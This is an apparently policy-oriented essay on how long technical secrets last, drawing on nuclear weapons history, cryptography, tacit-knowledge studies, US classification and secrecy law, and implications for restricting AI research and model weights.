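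France may have learned from a conversation which hydrogen bomb design would work. Pierre Billaud, who worked on the French bomb, described this with Venance Journé in *The Nonproliferation Review* in 2008. A French engineer, Michel Carayol, had the right idea in April 1967, but his colleagues did not take it up. That September William Cook, who had helped lead the British program, is said to have given the French military attaché in London some brief guidance. When the guidance reached the weapons scientists, they realized Carayol had been right. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

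Billaud had an interest in showing that the idea was French, and a hint passed on in private leaves little for historians to check. If his account is correct, Cook supplied almost no new physics but told the French which of their own ideas to pursue, and this helped only because they already had the right one.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, tested how far a newcomer could get toward a bomb using only published material. It asked young physicists to produce a credible design for a small country. American officials then used the term "Nth country problem" for the prospect that an unknown number of further states would build bombs. The declassified papers appear in a collection from the National Security Archive (2025).

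David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert's reaction could give away an answer. They still needed security clearances, because under US law any weapon design they produced would be secret from the moment they wrote it down.

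The laboratory had expected the experiment to last a year. It took nearly three, though the physicists worked part-time and the total came to about three person-years. They chose the harder of the two wartime bomb types, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and might have finished much sooner with the other. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results than scientific interest.

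Dobson and Selden submitted their final draft in December 1966, and a hypothetical test followed in April 1967. They then toured government agencies to brief officials before anyone told them whether the design would have worked. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, said that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang," of the same order as Hiroshima. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon without secret information. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton told State Department colleagues that the results had fairly serious implications for arms control.

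The physicists named two advantages over wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of published work on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. Nobody ran the experiment without those advantages, so it cannot show how much either one helped. The result also overstates what an average newcomer could do. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also worked at a weapons laboratory, and an appendix to their report lists possible security leaks they came across there and in print.

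They produced only a paper design. A country would still have needed plutonium, which the report called the major expense. It estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. The country would also have needed explosives plants, machine shops and people who knew how to use them. The two physicists thought their bomb would work without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

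The laboratory kept nearly everything about the experiment secret. It allowed officials to say openly only that the physicists had used nothing but unclassified sources and that they had succeeded. By Groves's reasoning, those facts were valuable to a government wondering whether to try.

### Secret ciphers that others found again

Cryptography is a better guide than nuclear weapons to how long a purely intellectual secret lasts. Someone who works out the idea behind a cipher has most of what they need, while someone who works out how to build a bomb still needs material such as plutonium.

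For centuries, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that in principle they did not need to. The recipient could publish one key for encrypting messages and keep another for reading them. Ellis could not find a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician new to the agency, heard about the problem in 1973 and solved it in an evening. Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a related method the next year.

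GCHQ kept all of this secret, but outsiders found it anyway. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997, so it hid who was first for 27 years. But it kept the idea from outsiders for only about six years, and the working method for about four.

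Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, stayed secret much longer. In the early 1970s IBM was designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 its team knew of the attack and had strengthened the design against it. The National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart, knew of it too. Don Coppersmith of the IBM team explained in 1994 that the company had kept quiet after talking to the agency, because publishing the design reasons would have revealed the attack. Eli Biham and Shamir discovered it independently and published it in 1990, about 16 years after IBM knew of it.

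The Data Encryption Standard had been public since the 1970s. Once Biham and Shamir had developed differential cryptanalysis, they could see that the cipher resisted this attack unusually well, and that small changes would have weakened it badly. This suggested that the designers had known about the attack. Many people had studied the cipher without working out the reason for its structure, much as Soviet chemists could not interpret the fallout from the Mike hydrogen bomb test.

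### How long until someone else finds it?

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 cases of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), they argued that most inventions arrive when existing knowledge makes them possible and enough people are looking. The sociologist Robert Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more. In 1961, Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. He thought that even discoveries with a single discoverer would often have had more, but rivals who were close to the answer stopped when they saw it in print.

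These lists show that rediscovery is common, but we can't use them to estimate how likely outsiders are to rediscover any particular secret. The collectors looked for discoveries that people had made twice, and nobody has a comparable list of discoveries that would have taken someone else decades longer to make. Nearly all the cases also come from open science, where rivals read the same journals. A secret program can withhold the earlier steps as well as the final one.

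Whether outsiders can work out an idea depends a great deal on whether they know the earlier steps. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet, and Lev Landau reached the idea independently in the Soviet Union in 1934. As far as Ord can tell, nobody else did for more than four years. Then news of fission spread in January 1939, and Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week. The Americans thought of a plutonium bomb in May 1940, the Germans that July and the British early in 1941. The Soviets had very good physicists but had not thought of it when their spies reported it in 1943.

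A simple calculation helps show what a prohibition could change. Suppose *n* groups work independently on a problem, each with a constant rate of *r* expected discoveries per year. The chance that nobody has solved it after *t* years is then e^(−*nrt*), and the average wait for the first discovery is 1/(*nr*) years.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each group's rate is 0.1 a year. With ten groups, the expected wait is one year, and the secret has about a 5 percent chance of lasting three years. With one group, the expected wait is ten years, and the chance of lasting three is about 74 percent. A ban that closes nine of the ten groups therefore makes the secret last ten times as long on average.

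Proof that the system works shortens the wait, because it raises *r*. Groups stop wasting effort on other goals and new money arrives, as happened in Moscow after Hiroshima and among AI companies after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Suppose a ban reduces ten groups to two, so that the expected wait goes from one year to five. If a licensed laboratory then demonstrates the forbidden system in public, without releasing any technical details, and each group's rate triples from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, the wait falls to about 20 months. That removes most of the delay the ban had added.

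The calculation assumes that all the groups are equally good, which they never are. When groups differ, their rates add up. If one state laboratory has a rate of 0.5 a year and nine small groups have 0.01 each, closing all nine lengthens the expected wait only from about 1.7 years to 2. University groups and small companies would probably be easier to close than a secret government program, so the number of groups a prohibition closed could be a poor guide to the time it gained.

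Groups can also fail in the same way, and then a second group adds much less than the formula suggests. Britain and Germany both mismeasured graphite, a reactor material, and wrongly gave up on it. The Americans eventually told the British about the error, but the Germans never found theirs.

It also matters whether the first group to make a discovery publishes it. If ten groups each have a success rate of 0.1 per year, the first success will come after a year on average. The other nine groups get the answer at once if it is published. If the first group stays silent, as GCHQ did, each of the others still has an average wait of ten years, which a leak would save.

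## Why is a stolen document often not enough?

A stolen document contains only the part of its author's knowledge that was put into words. In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied the rest by tracing how a new kind of laser spread among laboratories that were mostly free to talk about it.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

In early 1968, a Canadian defense laboratory first ran the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at a much higher pressure than anyone else had managed. The laboratory kept it secret until January 1970. After the announcement, scientists in Britain set out to build their own. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

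By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and some had internal reports as well as published papers. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins traced twelve such transfers, including some within North America. In four, someone worked temporarily at the source laboratory.

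The papers were not enough partly because scientists held information back. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article shows you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Scientists who received visitors often answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor had to know what to ask.

But the authors also left out some details because they did not know those details mattered. One was the position of the capacitor, a heavy component that stores electric charge. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, and the wire to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laser would have seen the metal frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode, as Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*.

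Sources could also mislead people unintentionally. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes, but also gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. Another laboratory tried to machine them that precisely and could not overcome the difficulties. But a British laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

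Only people who had built a working laser could teach others to build one. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made a laser himself, and both attempts failed. An intelligence officer who passes on a scientist's papers is in much the same position, with the details but no experience of building what they describe.

Collins did not think the TEA laser was typical. It was so new that nobody had learned the techniques for it as a student, and tacit skill is easier to see in experimental work than in theory. Authors can also write down far more than they usually do. A later article on the laser included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to build from it, but its staff first telephoned the authors, and after the call they changed the electrode material.

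The delay can be much longer than six months. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes measurements of sapphire that Russian scientists had made twenty years earlier. Scientists elsewhere needed years of effort to repeat them.

### What weapons designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the same idea to the bomb. They began with evidence that the first designers had badly underestimated the task. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once the plutonium arrived. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. In *Knowing Machines*, which contains a later version of the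 argument, MacKenzie writes that many of the hardest problems were in engineering. The laboratory had to learn to work with unfamiliar metals and to make explosives and electronics far more precise than anyone had needed before.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed later designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. By the late 1980s these designers had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated an explosion, but they still called a prediction "pretty good" if the test came within 25 percent of it. Experienced designers judged which parts of a program to trust and whether small defects in a weapon mattered. At Livermore they handled 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system about nicked or scratched parts. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers,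 and another estimated about seventy. One designer had tried and failed to put what he knew into a classified textbook.

Many of the designers opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to emphasize their own judgment. The case for continued testing was stronger if experience mattered more than calculation. MacKenzie acknowledges this but points out that the few laboratory employees who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have wanted to defend their programs.

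Other countries' bomb programs provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the designers said. If documents were enough, a country with a good description and the necessary material should have built a weapon quickly. The Soviet Union had the description from Fuchs and still took four years. Britain had much more, since over twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and helped compile a manual from memory for copying the American bomb. Fuchs was especially helpful with the manual because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work.

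In 1944 British planners expected that an atomic research establishment would need fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the program had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The British bomb took five years, longer than the American original, and its designers had to change the design twice. China took about nine years with little help on the weapon itself.

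Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed even though its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. One failed so badly that the tower holding the bomb was still standing afterward. These failures are weaker evidence about copying than they first appear, because Livermore had deliberately chosen a different kind of design.

The dates have the same problem as the Soviet ones, because each country also had to make its own uranium or plutonium. MacKenzie concedes that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Some of the record counts against him. Every country's first test seems to have worked, which is surprising if a missing skill could easily ruin a weapon. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb also made that step faster than the Americans had.

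The record best fits a modest version of the claim, that a program without tacit knowledge needs more people, makes more mistakes and takes longer, but can still succeed. Dennis reaches the same view in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, and calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower."

### Could a country forget how to build the bomb?

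MacKenzie and Spinardi also argued that if part of the skill of building nuclear weapons exists only in people, it is lost when they die unless they train successors. After a long enough break, even a country with complete records would have to reinvent part of the weapon, which would give other countries more time to notice. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they wrote that nuclear weapons could in this sense be "uninvented."

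They qualified this claim in several ways. Nobody is likely to forget that a bomb is possible, and the nuclear power industry would keep many of the related skills alive. A state might also settle for a crude weapon, which could require much less skill. The young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design on paper without ever having worked on a bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, thinks that a disarmed state could probably rebuild its weapons if it made this a national priority regardless of time and cost. He therefore thinks disarmament can become harder to reverse, but never irreversible.

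Buying equipment may not make up for missing skill. Iraq spent heavily on specialized equipment from Western companies, had plenty of computing power and searched the published literature thoroughly, but it still had no bomb in 1991, after roughly fifteen years. Lack of skill was not the only cause, since an Israeli air raid in 1981 had wrecked the reactor that may have been meant to supply its plutonium. But the international inspectors who took the program apart after the Gulf War found that the Iraqis had still had to develop much for themselves, and MacKenzie cites a judgment that the shortage of skilled people was the program's greatest weakness.

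In a 2012 article, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke described how American weapons laboratories repaired the credibility of their knowledge after nuclear testing stopped in 1992 by relying on simulation and smaller experiments. If this is right, a laboratory can replace one kind of expertise with another without losing the weapon. That is a good objection to the idea that a test ban alone would uninvent the bomb, but a weaker one to MacKenzie and Spinardi's larger claim, which concerned a country that had stopped designing weapons and training designers.

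Even a laboratory that stays open can lose important knowledge. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. A government plant at Oak Ridge stopped making it around 1989, and about a decade later the government needed more to refurbish an aging warhead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank added about $69 million to the refurbishment's cost and delayed it by at least a year.

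Better records would not have solved everything. According to a Los Alamos account published the same year, engineers reconstructed the old process but the material still came out wrong. They eventually found that Fogbank needed an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and that the new process removed it. The original workers had not known this, so a spy could have copied every page at the plant and questioned every worker without learning it.

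### People who carried the skill

A country without the necessary experience can often acquire the missing knowledge by trial and error. Carrigan gives an example from Iran, where engineers knew how to build centrifuges but many of their machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually discovered that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to cause the imbalance. They lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks to a mistake that an experienced visitor might have noticed on the first day.

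Gernot Zippe, whose 1960 report later helped Iraq, had that kind of experience. The Soviet Union captured Zippe, an Austrian, at the end of the Second World War and put him to work on centrifuges with a group of German scientists. The Soviets released him in 1956 but did not let him take his notes. Two years later he went to the University of Virginia, where he rebuilt the Soviet machine from memory for the US government. Keeping his notes therefore did little to contain the technology. Zippe's work became a starting point for the centrifuges of URENCO, an enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s.

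Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, then took the technology from URENCO to Pakistan. From 1972 he worked for a Dutch firm that did research for URENCO's Dutch arm, and his work included translating German documents about centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and knew which companies supplied the parts. Knowing the suppliers may have been as valuable as having the designs, because Pakistan could buy difficult components without first learning to make them.

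Pakistan still needed years to get its centrifuges working. Khan's enrichment project began in 1976, and by most accounts it did not produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb until the early or mid-1980s. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. American officials quoted by MacKenzie said that Pakistan then took several years to master the design, and one remarked that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try."

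Dennis thinks the Chinese gift hardly sped up the Pakistani bomb, because Pakistan still had to learn how to build one. He may be right about the design. But Pakistan was struggling to make enriched uranium, so if the reports are true, the uranium from China could have saved it a good deal of time once it had learned to use the design. Khan later promised Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have operated it.

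The United States made some of its payments to former Soviet weapons scientists through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the center in 1992, and from 1994 it gave the scientists grants for civilian research, usually at the institutes where they already worked. Tens of thousands eventually took part. Russia left the center in 2015, and the headquarters moved to Kazakhstan.

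The exodus to hostile states that Western governments feared never happened, but the grants may not be the main reason. Carrigan found that programs to reemploy the scientists had made slow progress after fifteen years, and that many scientists had emigrated to the West instead. Better evidence on the grants' effect comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and those who had received Western grants were less willing to go. But the recipients may already have differed from other scientists, and those who said they would consider such a job might not have taken one.

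Even a few departures could matter. Dennis reports that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach a specialized skill, and that the Western programs seem to have missed him. A general ban on AI would create a similar problem, because many skilled researchers would lose their jobs and countries that wanted to break the ban could try to recruit them. Paying these researchers to do permitted work would probably be cheaper than trying to stop them from traveling.

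### Know-how in biological weapons programs

Know-how was also a serious obstacle to making biological weapons, even though they might seem easier to copy than nuclear ones because their basic material can reproduce. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, scholars who have interviewed veterans of the Soviet program, found this to be the case there. In one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases, a plant in Kazakhstan had written procedures from older Soviet sites but still needed several years, and experienced people from those sites, to get them to work.

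Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difference between success and failure to management. Specialists need to stay long enough to learn from one another and be able to discuss what went wrong. Secrecy makes both harder. Compartmentalization, for example, prevents colleagues from sharing the small discoveries that make a procedure work.

Vogel found a similar dependence on experience in open science. Some published experiments that alarmed security officials relied on techniques that laboratory members had practiced for years, so someone who had only read the paper would have found the work much harder than it looked.

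This evidence comes largely from older programs and laboratories, and skills that once took years to acquire can become routine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a common method for copying DNA. At first, a laboratory using it depended on one technician with "golden hands." Later, companies built the skill into a machine that laboratories could buy, and users only had to learn to operate it. In the same way, a restricted program's tacit knowledge may lose its protective value even if nobody inside reveals it.

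### Can an AI assistant supply the missing skill?

An AI assistant could help a learner in a way a document cannot, because the learner can describe what went wrong and ask what to try next, as the British laser builders did when they telephoned a successful laboratory.

AI models can already answer many questions about solving practical laboratory problems. In 2025 the research organization SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about problems that arise in virus research. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions chosen to match their specialties.

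A good answer helps only if the learner can carry it out. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks related to virus research. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only ordinary internet resources. On the main measure, 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group.

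These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out either a useful benefit from AI or some hindrance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a secondary analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. But the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with anything from a success rate about a quarter lower to one more than two and a half times as high.

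The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. Models have improved since then, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. The trial is also weak evidence about trained scientists. Collins's laser builders already had the general skills, but often lacked one particular fact, such as where to put the capacitor. An assistant that had learned this fact from someone else's notes could have saved them months. It could not have learned about the impurity in Fogbank from the plant's old records, because nobody had written it down.

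### How much of AI development is tacit?

The products of AI research are unusually easy to copy. A copied file of model weights is identical to the original, whereas weapons plants could never make two warheads exactly alike, even from the same drawings. The tacit knowledge of the people who trained the model therefore does almost nothing to protect the weights from theft.

That knowledge matters more when someone wants to train a new model. When Meta trained its OPT-175B language model in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Training also became unstable at times, and the engineers had to decide when to return to an earlier saved version and which settings to change. Researchers need similar judgment to decide whether a technique that works on a small model is worth trying on a much larger one. They rarely publish all the ideas that failed,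 so this experience often spreads only when staff move between companies.

Meta published its engineers' logbook, which shows how much of this experience people can write down. AI researchers do most of their work on computers and leave behind code changes, experimental results and messages about what went wrong. A thief who copied all of these would get much more than a finished paper contains. They would still omit some of the reasons for people's decisions, but probably fewer than a weapons plant's records did.

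Outsiders can also acquire some of the missing skill quickly, because an AI researcher can try many ideas on small models in a few hours or days. Nuclear weapons designers, by contrast, had few full tests to learn from, partly because each one was so expensive. The experience of training the largest AI models is harder to get, because each attempt needs thousands of chips. Limits on computing power would therefore restrict the size of outsiders' models and also slow the trial and error through which they could replace knowledge that a licensed laboratory had kept secret.

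This protection would weaken if the laboratory's own AI systems became good at AI research. Such a system, if stolen, could write the code, diagnose failed training runs and explain the laboratory's methods to people who had never worked there. Fuchs gave the Soviets a description of the bomb, but they still had to find and train the people who could build it. Someone who stole such an AI system would get much of the necessary expertise along with it.

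## How does classification work, how long does it hold, and what does it cost?

Ordinary classification in the United States rests on executive orders, which each president can rewrite. An official with the authority to classify must judge that disclosure would damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The order reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* sets three levels (Top Secret, Secret and Confidential) and requires officials to leave information unclassified if they seriously doubt the need for secrecy. A leak does not declassify a document, even if a newspaper prints it. The system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private inventor's own idea falls outside it.

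### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress made an exception for atomic energy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. The category covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons," as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it for power. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that such information is "born classified," meaning that it is secret as soon as someone produces it. No official has to mark it, and the government decides only whether to release it.

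The government does not have to own the information either. In theory, a physicist who worked out a weapon principle on her own, without government money or documents, could not lawfully disclose it.

The first draft of the 1946 law would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information," but legislators found it hard to draw a line between the two. News of Soviet spying in Canada arrived while they were working on the bill, and they ended up controlling nearly everything. A law that tried to free alignment research while restricting algorithmic insights would need a similar line.

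The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies into nuclear power and relaxed the test for releasing information. It also let the government move some facts about the military use of weapons into a separate category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name.

Anyone who wants to see Restricted Data needs a security clearance, which the Energy Department calls a Q clearance, and must also need the information for a particular task. Quist traces this "need to know" rule to the civilian scientists who ran the National Defense Research Committee, a wartime agency set up in 1940, although Manhattan Project scientists often blamed the Army for it. The committee adopted strict compartmentalization partly to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Its secretary later judged that the work had not required such rigid rules, but that they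 had probably helped to win the military's trust.

People who break these laws can go to prison, but a trial may expose more of the secret. An article from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes how the FBI accused Peter Lee, a contractor for the national laboratories, of passing nuclear and radar secrets to Chinese scientists. The Navy withheld evidence to avoid drawing attention to its submarine program, and Lee got a fine, community service and a year in a halfway house. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer with a Q clearance, carried out printed pages about submarine reactors over several years. The FBI caught him because he tried to sell them to Brazil, which reported him, and he received 19 years in prison.

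The Atomic Energy Act also applies to some people who have taken no secrets. For nearly twenty years, Allen Ho, an engineer, recruited American nuclear experts to work for a Chinese company. He stole nothing from the government, but he was sentenced to two years in prison because he didn't have the permission the law required to export the experts' skills.

### How secrets are released

In November 1945 General Groves asked the physicist Richard Tolman to propose rules for releasing the Manhattan Project's results. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, which included Oppenheimer, thought tight control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously for the future," perhaps twenty years on (quoted in Quist).

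The committee listed reasons for and against releasing a document. One reason to release it was that outsiders could easily get the same result by theory or a minor experiment. The committee considered adding that the information could not be kept secret anyway, but rejected this, apparently thinking that the fear of spies did not justify a release.

Tolman had already helped to write a more exact test for the Smyth Report. Under this test, it counted in favor of publishing information if a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. In effect, Tolman and Smyth were estimating how much time publication would save a reader.

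Under the procedure that followed, a document went for review first to the head of the laboratory that had produced it, then to an expert in the field, and finally to a declassification officer. At first the Army withheld anything the written guide did not specifically allow, until scientists complained that reviewers were supposed to use their judgment. In August 1946 the senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information." About 500 documents had been released by the end of that year. In 1947 some 120 scientists and engineers reviewed about 1,200 more and recommended releasing over 1,000.

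A United Nations conference to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in August 1955, bore them out. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all released large amounts of reactor research for it. Physicists compared their measurements of how readily neutrons split uranium and plutonium. Each country had made its measurements separately and in secret, but the results agreed closely, so these governments had been hiding the same facts from one another for years.

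The releases also included the chemistry for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, a process with civilian and military uses. India built a plant using the published process in the early 1960s and used plutonium from the plant in its first nuclear test in 1974. India had capable chemists who might have managed without the American papers, but the papers surely made the work easier.

### Secrecy orders on patents

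The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions outside the nuclear field. The Patent Office must issue a secrecy order whenever the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an application would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor then gets no patent and faces up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can appeal and ask for compensation.

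The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which collects Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. Agencies imposed 356 new ones that year, compared with 45 in 2020. Most orders cover inventions that the government paid for or already controls. A few fall on private inventors (25 in 2023 and none in 2024). These "John Doe" orders restrict the speech of people who never agreed to keep a secret. According to the Federation, nobody had successfully challenged them in court as of 2007.

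A secrecy order can restrict only those who apply for a patent. Someone who posts a result online, or keeps it as a trade secret, never sends the Patent Office anything to review.

### Can the government stop a private person from publishing?

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with no clearance and little training in physics. He had worked from encyclopedias, published reports, interviews and weapons plant visits approved by the Energy Department. He wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb mostly kept citizens out of the debate over it.

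The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and that secret information in it would remain Restricted Data even if it was Morland's original work. James Goodale, a lawyer who had defended *The New York Times* when it published the Pentagon Papers, quoted this argument from the government's brief in the New York Law Journal.

In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. US courts very rarely allow such a prior restraint, because it stops speech before anyone has heard it. Warren accepted that the article would not let a reader build a hydrogen bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys" and get one sooner. His reasoning depended on how much time the article would save, which he had no way to measure. The secret was also less secure than the government had claimed. That May, a researcher for the American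 Civil Liberties Union found weapon reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where the government had put them by mistake.

The case ended before a higher court ruled. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, described similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One printed the letter on September 16, 1979, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The order had delayed publication by about six months, but by going to court the government had also revealed that Morland had got something important right.

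So no appeals court decided whether the government may treat a citizen's own idea as secret from birth. Part of the question came up again in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Export rules then treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and officials told him he needed a license because foreigners could read whatever he posted online. The same rules let anyone send a printed book of encryption code abroad.

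Bernstein sued in 1995. The trial judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Two of three appeals judges agreed in May 1999, but the court withdrew their opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before that hearing. The case ended in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against him.

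Neither case produced a binding ruling on the main question, because events outside the courtroom overtook each one. It is therefore unclear whether American courts would uphold a law that made AI findings secret from birth, or one that banned some AI research outright, as Scher and colleagues propose. The judges who sided with Bernstein relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads model weights that way, so the government would probably find it easier to restrict weights than a paper about how to train them.

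### How long does a secret last?

In 1970 a nine-member Pentagon advisory panel, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz and including Edward Teller, reported that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and that nobody should count on more than one year for vital information (Defense Science Board, 1970). The panel called the five-year figure a guess and offered no data for it.

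If secrets last five years on average, a program with many of them would have little protection. If every secret has the same constant risk of leaking, about 18 percent will leak within a year and only 37 percent will last five years. A laboratory that depends on ten such secrets, each leaking independently, will lose the first after six months on average.

The panel wanted to cut the amount of classified technical information by as much as 90 percent so that officials could protect the rest properly. Basic research and most early development would be open. The government would protect detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, mainly before a weapon entered service, and every document would have a release date, usually within one to five years. Some members would have preferred complete openness, but they agreed that the country would not accept it.

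Much of the panel's argument concerned the country's own progress. It credited the release of wartime research in 1946 with a large American lead in computers and microwave electronics, and doubted that the transistor would have developed so well in secret. These were the judgments of experienced scientists, but there is no way to test what would have happened under secrecy. The panel also claimed that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret. That was too strong, since the public still didn't know about Bletchley Park's wartime codebreaking when the panel wrote.

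Bletchley Park was the British center that broke German ciphers, including those of the Enigma machine. About 9,000 people worked there by early 1945. The Germans investigated several times whether the enemy was reading their messages, but they kept using Enigma to the end of the war. The British public learned the secret only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a book about it. The Soviet Union knew during the war, because John Cairncross, who probably also leaked the MAUD report, worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943 and passed decrypted messages to Moscow.

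The life of a secret therefore depends heavily on who is trying to learn it.

| Secret | Known to insiders from | Kept from a rival government for | Kept from the public for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAUD finding that a bomb was feasible | 1941 | about 3 months (Soviet Union) | about 4 years |
| Working principle of the hydrogen bomb | 1951 | about 3 years (Soviet Union) | about 28 years |
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | unknown | about 6 years |
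| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | unknown | about 16 years |
| British reading of Enigma | 1940 | the whole war (Germany); about 3 years or less (Soviet Union) | about 34 years |

These cases are well known, so they are weak evidence about the typical secret. They do suggest that a secret reaches a capable government with spies or good physicists in less than the panel's five years, but takes longer than that to reach the general public.

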